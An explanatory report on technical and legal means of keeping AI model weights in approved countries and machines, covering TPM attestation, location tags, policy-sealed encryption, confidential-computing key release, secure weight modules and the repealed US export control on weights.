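Approved software can still have faults even when its value matches. Every legitimate update changes the value, so somebody has to keep the list of approved values current and protect it from tampering. *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2015), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called this "a critical IT operations challenge".

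The registers also record what m1 loaded at start-up, which may differ from what it is running a month later. *Policy-Sealed Data* (Santos, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2012) deals with this by requiring the software to force a restart whenever a measured component changes.

One machine can also relay a genuine quote from another, and the random number alone does not prevent this. As in key release, the quote should also cover a fresh public key, so that only the machine that produced the quote can decrypt the verifier's reply.

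### A location tag written at installation

Bartock and colleagues, who worked at NIST, Intel and several security companies, built a small test cloud that kept virtual machines from moving to servers in the wrong country. Clouds move virtual machines between servers to balance the load, and a customer may not know when one crosses a border.

Setting up a server for this cloud requires physical access, because someone has to switch on the TPM features in its firmware settings. During set-up, the organisation in charge also writes a location tag into the TPM's permanent memory. Whenever the hypervisor starts, the server adds the tag to a register, so the signed quote covers the tag as well as the software.

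A service called the Trust Authority checks the quote and issues an authorisation token. The cloud's management software can then place a virtual machine on that server. Before moving a virtual machine between servers, the software checks both servers, which must have the same processor architecture and type of hypervisor. Bartock and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements often, for example every five minutes.

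This would have prevented the mistake with m7, the spare machine in country B whose technician copied m2's start-up settings, including `country=a`. The location tag is in m2's TPM, so copying the settings doesn't copy the tag, and m7 fails the check unless somebody tags it as being in country A.

The tag does not show whether a correctly tagged server has moved. In NIST's sample report, the software compares the current tag with a "golden" location value recorded at set-up. If the operator takes m3 to country B, the tag goes with it and still matches. A pass shows that nobody has changed the tag, and is evidence of where m3 was at installation. If a server has been switched off without explanation, the owner could reduce this risk by excluding it until an inspector has seen it again.

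The tag's value also depends on who wrote it. A tag written by the owner's inspector is a hard-to-alter record of an inspection, while one written by the operator is the operator's own label, stored more securely.

The design doesn't use a location sensor, so there is none for anyone to spoof. The test cloud also kept its management traffic on a separate network, which limited who could relay a report. But the operator runs that network, so the separation mainly protects against outsiders.

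The gap is larger for model weights, because the tags were on the servers that ran the virtual machines, while the virtual machines' files were on a shared storage device. Checking m1 before it runs Model M does not establish where the device holding the weights file is. The tag also does not stop an operator from copying the file without using the management software, though encryption can make such a copy unreadable.

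### Excalibur

Santos and colleagues built Excalibur, a system that encrypts data under a policy so that only machines satisfying the policy can decrypt it. They call this policy-sealed data. A policy might require a particular hypervisor and a location in Germany (`country = "DE"`).

They had three objections to using TPMs directly in a cloud. A TPM's own sealing function ties data to one machine with one software configuration, so a customer could not store data on one server and open it on another. TPMs were also slow, taking about a second for many commands. And if customers could query every TPM, they could learn how many servers the provider had and what software each one ran, which the provider might want to keep secret.

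Excalibur uses attribute-based encryption. Anyone with the public encryption key can encrypt data under a logical condition. Each decryption key has a set of attributes built into it, and it works only if those attributes satisfy the condition. A central service called the monitor issues the decryption keys each time a server starts:

1. The server identifies its TPM, and the monitor sends a random number.
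2. The server returns a quote covering the random number, its software measurements and a new public key.
3. The monitor looks for certificates that match both the TPM's identity and the software. It combines their attributes into a description of the server, such as its country and hypervisor.
4. The monitor sends a decryption key with those attributes, encrypted with the server's new public key. A relayed report is therefore of no use to the machine that relays it.

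The server keeps the decryption key in ordinary memory, so a restart erases it and the server has to pass the check again.

A certifier checks where a server is and signs a certificate that links the identity of the server's TPM to a country. The cloud provider can do this itself or appoint an outside body, and customers can see who the certifiers are before they trust the system. As with NIST's tag, the system does not detect later moves. If a server moves from country A to country B, it keeps the same TPM, so it will still receive a key for country A after its next restart unless someone withdraws the certificate.

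Santos and colleagues designed Excalibur to protect against an administrator who manages the servers remotely and may be careless or malicious. This person can restart servers, install software, read disks and listen to the network, but cannot touch the hardware. The design assumes that the other staff, who install the machines, guard the building and certify the locations, are trustworthy. This division of roles is realistic inside a large cloud company, but it does not protect Model M if the company is dishonest. A government that can compel the company may also be able to give orders to the trusted staff.

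The monitor also has to be trustworthy, because anyone who extracted its master key could create a decryption key for any set of attributes and decrypt every sealed copy they could reach. Customers therefore check the monitor's TPM quote before sealing anything. A monitor shares its master key only with another machine certified as a monitor.

In simulations, one monitor took about 15 seconds to check 10,000 servers that had all restarted at once, or 1.5 milliseconds per server. The monitor can work this fast even with slow TPMs because each server's own TPM prepares its quote, and the monitor reuses decryption keys for servers with the same attributes.

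Customers' checks of the monitor could become a bottleneck, because its single TPM could sign only about one quote per second. Santos and colleagues solved this by combining many customers' random numbers into one hash and signing that. Each customer receives the extra hashes needed to confirm that its number was included, about ten when a thousand customers' numbers are combined.

In a test on Eucalyptus, an open-source cloud system, Excalibur slowed only the management of virtual machines, such as moving them. Sealing and unsealing do not involve the monitor, so its workload does not grow with the amount of data.

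### Sealing Model M to country A

The owner of Model M checks the monitor and obtains the public encryption key. It then encrypts the 1 TB of weights with an ordinary random key, K, because attribute-based encryption is too slow for large files. Finally it encrypts K under this policy:

```
country = "A" and hardware = "approved"
```

The sealed package contains the encrypted weights, the policy and the encrypted K. The owner added the `hardware` attribute, so a certifier would have to inspect the machines and vouch for it.

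The copy on m2 is permitted. When m2 starts, its TPM signs a quote, and the monitor finds certificates for approved software, approved hardware and country A. The monitor then sends m2 a decryption key with those attributes. That key decrypts K, and K decrypts the weights.

Suppose somebody copies the sealed package to m6, which has approved hardware but is in country B. When m6 starts, its certificates give its country as B, so the monitor sends it a key with that attribute. That key does not satisfy the policy, so K stays encrypted and m6 cannot read or run its copy.

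The copy on m6 still breaks the placement rule, because sealing has kept custody out of country B but not the encrypted file.

The refusal also depends on where the certifier last saw the machine. m7 would be refused even if it had m2's typed settings, because no certificate links its TPM to country A. But m3 could still open the weights after being secretly moved to B.

The policy does not limit the number of copies either. If ten machines in country A match it, all ten can decrypt Model M, although the owner wanted a limit of three. To enforce that limit, the policy would have to require an attribute that certifiers give to only three machines.

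Data copied into a new database table can lose the original table's placement restriction. Sealing avoids this problem because an Excalibur package contains its own policy. When a virtual machine moves or is suspended, the modified cloud software seals its contents again under the same policy. The owner still has to trust that software while the weights are in memory, because an authorised machine could save a readable copy.

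If a decryption key leaks, the owner can encrypt K again without processing the whole 1 TB. This protects the packages the owner can find and replace, but anyone with the leaked key and an old package can still open that package.

### Satellite location and replicas in public clouds

In *Enforcing Data Geolocation Policies in Public Clouds using Trusted Computing*, Abbas and Aslam (2023) get the location from a satellite receiver. A program on each server reads the coordinates, converts them to a place name such as a country, and adds a hash of the name to TPM register 15. Registers 0 to 7 hold the measurements of the server's hardware and software.

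The customer gives the data key to an independent attestation server and uploads encrypted data with a signed list of permitted regions. A storage server in one of those regions sends a quote from its TPM to the attestation server. If the location and software are acceptable, the attestation server encrypts the data key so that only that TPM can release it, and only while its registers have the approved values. A machine that relayed another server's quote would therefore not get a usable key.

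Replicas may go to servers outside the permitted regions as long as they remain encrypted. This lets a customer keep backups where storage is cheap and read them only in approved places. Doing the same for Model M would mean dropping the rule about where encrypted copies may be kept and relying on custody alone.

Unlike a tag or certificate, the receiver can detect that the server has moved. The program checks the location regularly, partly because some data centres are built in shipping containers and can be moved. If the location changes, the program adds the new location's name to register 15, and the TPM will not release the data key again. But the server keeps the key in memory after unsealing it once, so the software would also have to erase that copy, although an ordinary move involves switching the server off, which clears the memory.

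Abbas and Aslam also describe an earlier design, from 2019, that adds motion sensors. If the sensors detect movement, the server has to determine its location and pass the third party's check again.

Satellite reception is a problem indoors. The receiver worked poorly in their basement laboratory, and an external one took 30 seconds to find its position from a cold start. They suggest putting one receiver on the roof and letting all the servers read its position from a shared database. This is cheaper than giving each server a receiver, but it measures the roof's position rather than each server's, and the owner also has to trust the database and the network. A server that moved but could still read the old database would report its old location.

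The experiment tested whether the parts worked together, not whether they could resist a determined operator. Everything ran on one computer, with a mobile phone as the satellite receiver, a software imitation of a TPM, and ten simulated disks whose regions were typed in as labels. Releasing the key took 0.743 seconds and is needed only once while the server remains approved. Abbas and Aslam reported an overhead of 0.50 per cent when writing files of 1 MB to 1,000 MB, which they attributed to requesting the protected key. These figures suggest that the method would be fast enough, but the experiment did not use a physical TPM or a file as large as Model M.

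Abbas and Aslam treat the security of satellite signals as out of scope. They acknowledge that someone with administrator rights on a server and physical access to it could make its TPM record a false location. They consider such access unlikely for an ordinary attacker, but the company that operates m1 has both. The design, like Excalibur, is therefore much better suited to an honest operator with an unreliable employee than to a dishonest operator.

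### The IETF draft on verifiable geofencing

*Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for combining software checks and location in one report. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is hosting the proposal, which comes from engineers at JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Oracle and other organisations. One stated use is to release decryption keys or model weights only to machines running approved software inside an approved area.

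The latest version, number 03, is dated 13 June 2026 and expires on 15 December. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, a set of slides for the IETF's 125th meeting, sought the draft's adoption by a working group, with the aim of making it a standard. The IETF still lists the draft as an individual submission, and it has no formal standing as a standard.

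Several parties contribute to a report:

| Party | What it supplies | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| TPM manufacturer | Proof that the TPM is genuine | The TPM's certificate |
| The machine's TPM | Start-up measurements | Those measurements and a hash of the other evidence |
| Location sensor | Coordinates | No signature required |
| Mobile network (optional) | Where the network detects the device | The location data only |
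| Administrator or supplier | Approved software values and the boundary | No signature specified |

The hash that the TPM signs covers the location data, the sensor's identity, the software that assembled the report, a random number and the time. The verifier recomputes the hash and rejects the report if the two differ. This prevents anyone from combining the location from one report with the software measurements from another. If the report passes, the verifier tells the owner's key service, which decides whether to release the key.

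The approved boundary is a shape on a map. For Model M, it could follow the border of country A or, more strictly, the fences of the approved sites. Krishnan and colleagues leave open who should decide which shape corresponds to which legal jurisdiction and who should keep that record up to date.

A machine can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it is inside the boundary without revealing anything more about its location. Its software computes the proof from the machine's coordinates and the boundary, and the TPM signs a hash of the proof. The verifier downloads the full proof, checks that its hash matches the signed one, and then checks the proof itself.

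A mathematically valid proof can still give the wrong answer if the boundary was programmed incorrectly, so Krishnan and colleagues require an independent audit of that program. They also advise against this method for servers in known data centres, where the location is rarely secret. Model M's owner would do better to ask for the exact coordinates, which it can compare with the approved site and with the result of a timing test.

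A valid signature does not make the coordinates correct, because the TPM will sign whatever the sensor supplies, including false data. The draft therefore advises implementers not to rely on the TPM alone. It recommends using satellite signals with cryptographic authentication (such as those of Europe's Galileo system), comparing several satellite systems, and checking for sudden jumps in position.

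The draft ranks location evidence in four levels. The lowest is a single unauthenticated satellite reading. The highest requires authenticated satellite signals, independent confirmation from a mobile network, and checks for anomalies. The mobile network helps because an attacker has to deceive it as well as the satellite receiver. But Krishnan and colleagues warn that someone could coerce a network operator into making false statements. If m3 were secretly in country B, B's government might be able to coerce the local operator.

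When a machine moves, the draft calls for a new report and a new location check. It also describes an optional log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so that missing reports can be noticed. A gap could result from a power cut or from the machine being moved to another country, and the owner could withhold further keys until the operator explains it. A verifier may accept old results for longer from sites with poor connections, which gives a machine more time to move undetected.

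The draft does not yet solve relaying between machines. In a data centre, a few servers with location sensors could serve a whole cluster, but this requires proof that the other servers are nearby. Krishnan and colleagues leave this to future documents and mention strict limits on round-trip time as one safeguard.

An ordinary TPM may be too slow to give a useful distance bound. If signing takes a second and the owner doesn't subtract that time, the bound is 100,000 km, which doesn't exclude any place on Earth. Abbas and Aslam cite an experiment in which a TPM needed only 9 ms to process a proof, but even that corresponds to 900 km. The owner would need faster signing hardware or a reliable minimum signing time to subtract.

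Some implementations of the draft may also go back to relying on the operator's word for a machine's location. For cloud services, Krishnan and colleagues expect the location to typically come from the provider's own statement about its region. Their reference software tries to get the location from a mobile network and a satellite receiver, and can fall back on a configuration file. A location from that file is a label someone typed in, like those in CockroachDB and Ceph, even though a TPM signs it. Model M's key service should therefore check how the machine obtained its location and refuse any location that comes only from a file.

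A machine's location also doesn't show who controls it. The draft refers to a separate Intel scheme for signed statements about who possesses the hardware, and an owner could require those statements as well.

The same method could restrict remote use. The draft suggests letting support staff perform administrative tasks only when they prove they are in a permitted area. For Model M, an engineer in country B then could not open an administrative session on m1, even with a valid password. The proof would come from the engineer's own device, so its sensor would need the same safeguards as a server's.

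## Releasing the decryption key only to approved processors

Excalibur sends a decryption key to a server whose TPM has reported approved software. But Santos and colleagues designed it for ordinary servers, which hold the decrypted data in unprotected memory. Chip makers now sell processors and accelerators with protected memory that a machine's administrator should not be able to read. With this hardware, the owner of Model M could store the encrypted file anywhere, as in Abbas and Aslam's design, and release the key only to approved machines.

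NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, describes such a system in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, a reference architecture last updated in June 2026. The architecture is for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines but should not be able to read its weights.

### How NVIDIA's design releases a key

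The model runs in a confidential virtual machine. The host's software can start and stop this machine, but the processor prevents it from reading the machine's memory. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, every component that can access readable weights must be inside the boundary that attestation covers. For Model M on m1, the steps in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* would be:

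1. The owner builds and signs an image of the virtual machine, a file that contains its operating system and the software that runs the model. The owner also encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service, with a policy on who may receive it.
2. The operator sets up m1's firmware, switches on the accelerators' protected mode and starts the virtual machine from the owner's image. The encrypted weights can come from any disk or network store.
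3. A verifier sends a fresh random number. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the accelerators, along with measurements (hashes) of the virtual machine itself, all tied to that number.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy and with reference values, which are the measurements that approved firmware and software should produce.
5. If everything matches, the key service confirms who is asking and sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
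6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, an altered virtual machine, disabled security features and revoked certificates. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* also requires the system to "fail closed", so m1 gets no key if its evidence does not match, whatever the reason.

NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes a related design for FLARE, NVIDIA's software for training one model across several organisations' machines. It includes a very short sample policy that refuses every request unless its measurement equals a given hash. The hash covers the virtual machine's firmware, the core of its operating system, its start-up options and the small program that asks for the key, so the policy refuses the request if any of these changes.

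The FLARE design also disables all logins to the virtual machine and blocks every network port that isn't on an approved list. Without these restrictions, an administrator could log in and copy the weights out of protected memory. One weak point is a log partition that the design leaves unencrypted so the host can read it when something fails. Faulty code inside the virtual machine could write weights there, and the hardware would not stop it.

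The verifier needs evidence from the processor as well as from the accelerators. Intel explains that an accelerator's protected environment relies on the processor's to establish trust and manage the data passing between them. A report on the accelerator alone could come from a genuine, approved chip controlled by unapproved software. An operator might also combine reports from two different machines. To prevent this, *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a report format for Microsoft's Azure cloud that lets a key service confirm that the processor, virtual machine and accelerators belong together before it releases a key.

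Model M would strain current versions of the design. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* reports a validation on servers with RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell accelerators, which have 96 GB of memory each, so the weights alone would fill at least 11 of them. In NVIDIA's previous generation, Hopper, one protected mode allows only one accelerator per virtual machine. A second mode allows several, but data travels unencrypted over the links between them, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Speed seems less of an obstacle, since NVIDIA reports a "minimal" performance loss in its own tests of Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell.

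### Who builds the software and who holds the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a model owner who wants to hide the weights from everyone else, users who want to hide their prompts and the model's answers, and a company running the machines that wants to assure both that it cannot see their data. An honest operator therefore has a commercial reason to accept these restrictions.

The parties' interests conflict over who builds the virtual machine's image. In NVIDIA's design the model's owner builds it, which protects the weights but gives users no assurance that the image isn't recording their prompts. If the operator built it, the owner would have no assurance that the image isn't leaking the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties read the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. Each party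 can then compile the code it has read and check that the file's hash matches the one in the policy.

The location of the key service matters even more, because whoever runs it may be able to decrypt the weights. In NVIDIA's flow, the owner puts the key in an "on-prem" service, meaning one at a company's own site. That site might belong to the operator of m1. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* separates the authority that releases keys from the host's administrators, but says the design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator.

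The owner could run the key service on its own machine. It would then have to secure a connection to m1 and write software that checks attestation reports correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a difficult engineering task. The owner could instead put the key service inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND as requiring this for the models that would be most dangerous if stolen. However, some protected virtual machines have no permanent storage, and a key held only in memory is lost when the machine stops.

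For risky models, the white paper also suggests keeping the key service offline until a machine needs to load the weights. This would suit Model M because it runs on only three machines, which seldom need to restart. But a machine that crashes at night cannot reload the model until somebody connects the key service.

### Three machines ask for the key

Suppose the owner's policy requires approved processors and accelerators, current firmware and the owner's image. Three machines have the encrypted file and request the key:

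| Machine | Country | Hardware | Firmware | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | A | approved | current | key released |
| m2 | A | approved | outdated | refused |
| m6 | B | approved | current | key released |

The decision on m1 is correct. Refusing m2 is also correct because old firmware can have known flaws, even though m2 is in the right country and its operator may have just missed an update. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of a similar danger with retired software. An attacker can start an old version that the key service still accepts, obtain the key, and exploit the flaw that led to the version's retirement.

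The owner therefore has to remove old reference values from the policy when it learns of a flaw. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* recommends preserving "rollback values" when the virtual machine's image changes, which lets a company return to the previous version if the new one fails. This is sensible as long as the key service doesn't continue to accept those values automatically. Model M's owner could keep them on file and reactivate them only after checking that the old version is safe.

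An update can also cause a refusal if the operator installs it before the owner has approved the new measurements. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists this kind of firmware drift among the events operators should prepare for.

Refusing to release the key doesn't affect a machine that already has it. If a machine receives the key at nine and the owner learns of a flaw at noon, the weights are still in the machine's memory. NVIDIA's procedures include an emergency stop for key release, but this only blocks later requests. But the owner builds the virtual machine's image, so they can program the virtual machine to shut down unless it passes a new check every few hours.

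The decision on m6 is wrong. The evidence from m6 meets every condition in the policy because ordinary attestation describes the hardware and software but not their location. The entries in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include the accelerator's model, its identifier, the random number, and checks on its driver and firmware. Moving an accelerator from country A to country B changes none of these.

The owner can improve the policy by using the identifiers to make the key service accept only the chips in m1, m2 and m3. The service will then refuse m6 and enforce the limit of three machines. But, as with Excalibur, if someone secretly moved m3 to B, it would still receive the key.

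To stop that, the policy needs separate evidence of location. Fortanix, whose key-management software NVIDIA used in its validation, lists region among the conditions its service checks, but that check is only as reliable as the source of the region value.

Key release also makes timing tests more useful against an unrecorded copy on m4. Without it, m4 can avoid the tests by not replying. If the weights are encrypted and the owner requires a quick signed reply before releasing the key, m4 cannot read the weights without replying.

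### Tessera and keys for a single device

An owner can also encrypt the weight key so that only one particular chip can decrypt it. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes this for phones and other small devices where the main processor and AI accelerator share memory. On one such device without this protection, Naskar used ordinary administrator rights to recover every weight of three small models.

Tessera would keep only encrypted weights in the shared memory:

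1. The manufacturer puts a private key into the chip, where software cannot read it, and certifies the matching public key.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key. It then encrypts that key with the chip's public key, together with a fingerprint that identifies the approved application.
3. When the application loads the model, a secure part of the chip recovers the weight key, checks the application's identity and passes the key to a decryption circuit.
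4. The circuit decrypts the weights in blocks of 64 bytes on their way to the accelerator. Readable weights exist only in the accelerator's own small memory, and only for the part of the model in use.

The method could be fast because the circuit uses each block's memory address to compute how to decrypt it, so this computation can start before the data arrives. On three existing machines, Naskar found that the cryptographic step took 4.2 to 16.8 nanoseconds in software, while fetching data from memory took 38.7 to 71.6 nanoseconds.

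Naskar uses those measurements to project a throughput of 22.1 GB/s, or 98.4 per cent of the speed without encryption. Nobody has built the chip, so this throughput has not been measured. The calculation also leaves out some of the delays that occur when several parts of a chip use memory at once, and Naskar describes such figures as idealised upper bounds.

Tessera is too small for Model M. At 22.1 GB/s, reading the weights once would take about 45 seconds. Its block numbering covers at most 256 GiB, so the owner would have to split the file into four separately encrypted parts. The design also can't yet detect changes to the encrypted weights, so someone with physical access to the memory could corrupt the model without being able to read it. Naskar calls this the most important gap to close before production.

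The principle could still work on larger chips. Model M's owner could make a separate key package for each of m1, m2 and m3, and no fourth machine could open any of them. The machines would not need to contact a key service, which helps at sites with poor connections. But the owner could not withdraw a package later, so m3 could still open its package next year, even if it had been moved to country B. To get both protections, the owner could bind the key to the device and require the device to pass a new check at each start.

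### Erasing a model by destroying its key

The owner can quickly withdraw Model M by destroying every copy of the key. This makes every encrypted copy of the weights unreadable, including the unrecorded backup on m4. To delete the files themselves, the owner would have to find each one and trust whoever has it to erase it. A typical key is only 32 bytes long and should exist in very few places.

The owner still has to be sure that no copy of the key remains in the key service, its backups or the memory of a machine that passed the check. An operator cannot prove that it kept no copy of a key, for the same reason it cannot prove this about a file. The evidence that no copy remains is better if the key has only ever been in hardware that does not export it.

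Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against using one key for too many copies of a model. If the owner encrypted each machine's copy with a different key, it could destroy one machine's key and leave the others running.

Destroying the key does not affect weights that somebody has already decrypted and copied. Suppose m1 receives the key on Monday. On Tuesday, a fault in the serving software writes the decrypted weights to an unprotected disk, and on Wednesday somebody takes that disk to country B. The owner destroys the key on Thursday. The encrypted files on m1, m2, m3 and m4 are now useless, and m1 will lose its working copy when it restarts. The weights on the disk in country B are still usable because they are not encrypted.

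Readable copies made before the weights were encrypted, such as insecure backups, cause the same problem. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest training and encrypting the weights inside a protected environment, so that even the owner never has a readable file.

If no unencrypted master copy exists, losing the key means losing the model, so the owner will want backups of the key. Each backup makes accidental loss less likely but adds another copy that the owner must find and destroy to erase the model.

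### An operator with physical access

NVIDIA's design is meant to protect the weights from the operator of the server. NVIDIA says it protects against people with privileged access to the host, storage, network or data centre who act through "normal platform control". It excludes physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing. The operator is best placed to attack the hardware because it owns the building and the server.

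Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on commercial hardware of this kind. Companies that sell confidential computing generally reply that their products do not promise to stop such attacks. The Canadian AI developer Cohere, in its *Security Model*, counts attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, which aims to make reading protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack".

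That is a reasonable standard for most business data and enough to deter an operator that only wants to cut costs. It is much weaker against a dishonest operator with a buyer offering €100 million for Model M, because that sum would cover specialists, equipment and several ruined servers. An operator compelled by law can truthfully say that it has no key, but it may still have to hand over the machine.

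An attacker who obtained the key that one approved chip uses to sign its reports could forge reports for an unprotected machine anywhere, and the key service would send that machine the decryption key. Allowing the encrypted files to be stored anywhere increases this risk, because more people would have a file to decrypt. The owner can reduce the risk by accepting only listed chips, revoking a chip's certificate at the first sign of compromise, and investigating if one chip seems to make requests from two places. Restricting where the encrypted files are stored would add a second barrier.

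Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, consider current accelerators inadequate against the most capable states. Their preliminary draft, which security staff from several AI developers helped to shape, makes three main criticisms:

- Blackwell accelerators depend on the processor's protected environment to isolate their memory and verify code. If that environment fails, the accelerator cannot protect the weights by itself.
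- Chip makers leave physical attacks out of the threats they design for.
- Current chips cannot stop someone from combining individually permitted operations in a way that moves data out.

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that control access to their own memory, encrypt the links between chips, and resist tampering wherever data is readable. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does some of this by removing the owner's need to trust the host processor. Developers could deal with combined operations without new chips by merging many operations into larger programs and verifying that these do not leak data, though this may make the software harder to build. Until better accelerators exist, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues also relies on guarded, isolated buildings.

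Outsiders can only partly check the chips now on sale. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) uses scattered documents and experiments to reconstruct how Hopper's protected mode works, because public specifications are lacking. The security company CENSUS tested Intel processors with NVIDIA accelerators on Google's cloud and validated them using Intel's and NVIDIA's own attestation services. An owner who relies on attestation has to trust the chip makers about the hardware instead of the operator.

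### The secure weight module

Some security specialists want dedicated hardware for weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible areas of work. A "tamper-proof secure weight module", which Gekker and colleagues define as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse, came eighth in importance. Protecting AI systems with confidential computing came fourth.

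The closest existing device is probably the hardware security module, a box that banks and other companies use to protect cryptographic keys. It does calculations with the keys inside the box and returns only the results, and some versions erase the keys if somebody opens the case. A module for weights could similarly take in prompts, return only answers, and destroy its decryption key if it detected tampering. A dishonest operator would then have to defeat the enclosure to reach the weights, a protection that NVIDIA's design lacks.

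Protecting a model this way is harder than protecting a key, because a model is much larger and needs far more computing power. A module containing everything that handles readable weights would have to enclose several accelerators, their memory and the links between them, while still letting out their heat. A smaller module could store the weights and send them encrypted to outside accelerators. But those accelerators would have to decrypt the weights to use them, so they would need the tamper protection that Thiergart and colleagues find missing today.

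Encryption itself should need little of a chip's area or power. Naskar estimates that an encryption circuit handling 22.4 GB/s would take up 0.04 square millimetres and use 90 milliwatts. An H100, one of NVIDIA's Hopper accelerators, reads its memory about 150 times faster than that. A circuit scaled up in proportion would need about 6 square millimetres and 13 watts, which is less than 1 per cent of the H100's area and about 2 per cent of its power.

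The enclosure and its upkeep would probably cost much more. Technicians could not replace a faulty part without opening the module, and a false alarm could put an expensive machine out of service. Chip makers would also have to cooperate early. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that developers must approach vendors while a chip's architecture is still being planned.

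The module is still a proposal by Gekker and colleagues, and it was not among the six areas that their experts considered most cost-effective. Some of the researchers work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which discloses that it could profit from several of the recommendations, though the module is not one of the examples it names.

Even a perfect module would run Model M just as well in country B, unless it also required evidence of its own location.

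## United States export rules and location checks on AI chips

Most of the safeguards so far depend on an owner who wants to keep a model in one place, but a government can impose the same limit on unwilling owners. In January 2025 the United States wrote a rule on where companies could keep the most advanced weights, but it never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. American controls now focus on AI chips, and Congress is close to requiring exporters to verify where those chips are.

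### The 2025 control on model weights

US export regulations give each type of controlled item a classification number. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, created number 4E091 for model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

Export control number 4E091 covered the weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations, unless the developer had published the weights for anyone to download. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the count included both initial training and any later training.

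Because the threshold measured the computation used in training, Model M's 1 TB size does not determine whether the rule would have covered it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. If Model M used all of its trillion parameters on every token, it would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters on each token. If Model M used a thirtieth of them, it would reach the threshold after about 500 trillion tokens.

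Sending covered weights to any other country required a licence. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, lists 18 allied destinations for which the Bureau would normally approve a licence, including Canada, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Bureau would normally refuse licences for all other destinations.

An exception let some companies skip the application. Under eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, the official online text of the regulation, a company could receive weights without a licence if it met three conditions:

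- The company, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in the United States or one of the allied destinations.
- The company receiving the weights was outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia.
- The building where it stored the weights met three sets of security requirements, whether or not the Bureau had approved the building for other purposes.

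Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* says the security requirements cover chip and data protection, AI-specific cybersecurity, and staff vetting. They were due to apply from 15 January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule.

Under these terms, an American company could have kept Model M in a secure data centre in Brazil without a licence, while a Brazilian company in the same building would probably have been refused one. The placement rule for Model M has conditions on location and hardware. The American rule also had a condition on ownership, which makes sense if the danger is that a government could legally compel the operator to cooperate.

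The control also covered weights trained abroad if the training took place in a facility built around American AI chips, according to a 2026 article in the National Law Review.

The rule restricted people's access to weights less strictly than transfers of the files. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", but ArentFox Schiff describes an exemption that covered permanent employees. The rule also did not cover ordinary remote use, because a server can answer a foreign customer's question without sending out the weights.

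### The case for the rule, and its withdrawal

The Bureau argued that sending an advanced model to any foreign country increased the risk of theft or diversion, even if the recipient was a trusted company in an allied state. It singled out the weights because model designs and supporting code are often public, or are easier to reconstruct than the weights are to train. But it accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it set conditions instead of a ban.

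The argument about theft is persuasive because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Enforcement was the weaker part, because weights can leave the country over a network in minutes, without passing through customs as a crate of chips would. The Bureau would have depended largely on companies to report their own exports, much as the Irish regulator depended on TikTok.

Freely available models also reduced what the rule could achieve. The National Law Review article puts the best Chinese models only months behind the American ones, and anyone can download several of them. A country that could not get a licence for an American model could use one of those instead. This is a good argument against controlling models that have close public equivalents, but it is weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that no public model has yet, because a delay of a few months could give defenders time to prepare.

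Industry and allied governments objected to the rule's effects, and the new administration dropped it in May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The notice did not appear for 18 months, so 4E091 stayed in the regulations but was not enforced. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the May 2025 announcement was a rule that the Bureau should have submitted to Congress.

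The Bureau stopped enforcing the rule before its security requirements for buildings took effect. No company had to meet them, so there is no record of whether they would have worked.

### What American law covers now

The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that it removed 4E091, the provision on weights trained abroad, and the licence exception with its storage conditions. As of early December 2026, US export regulations have no classification for weights and no general standard for buildings abroad that hold them.

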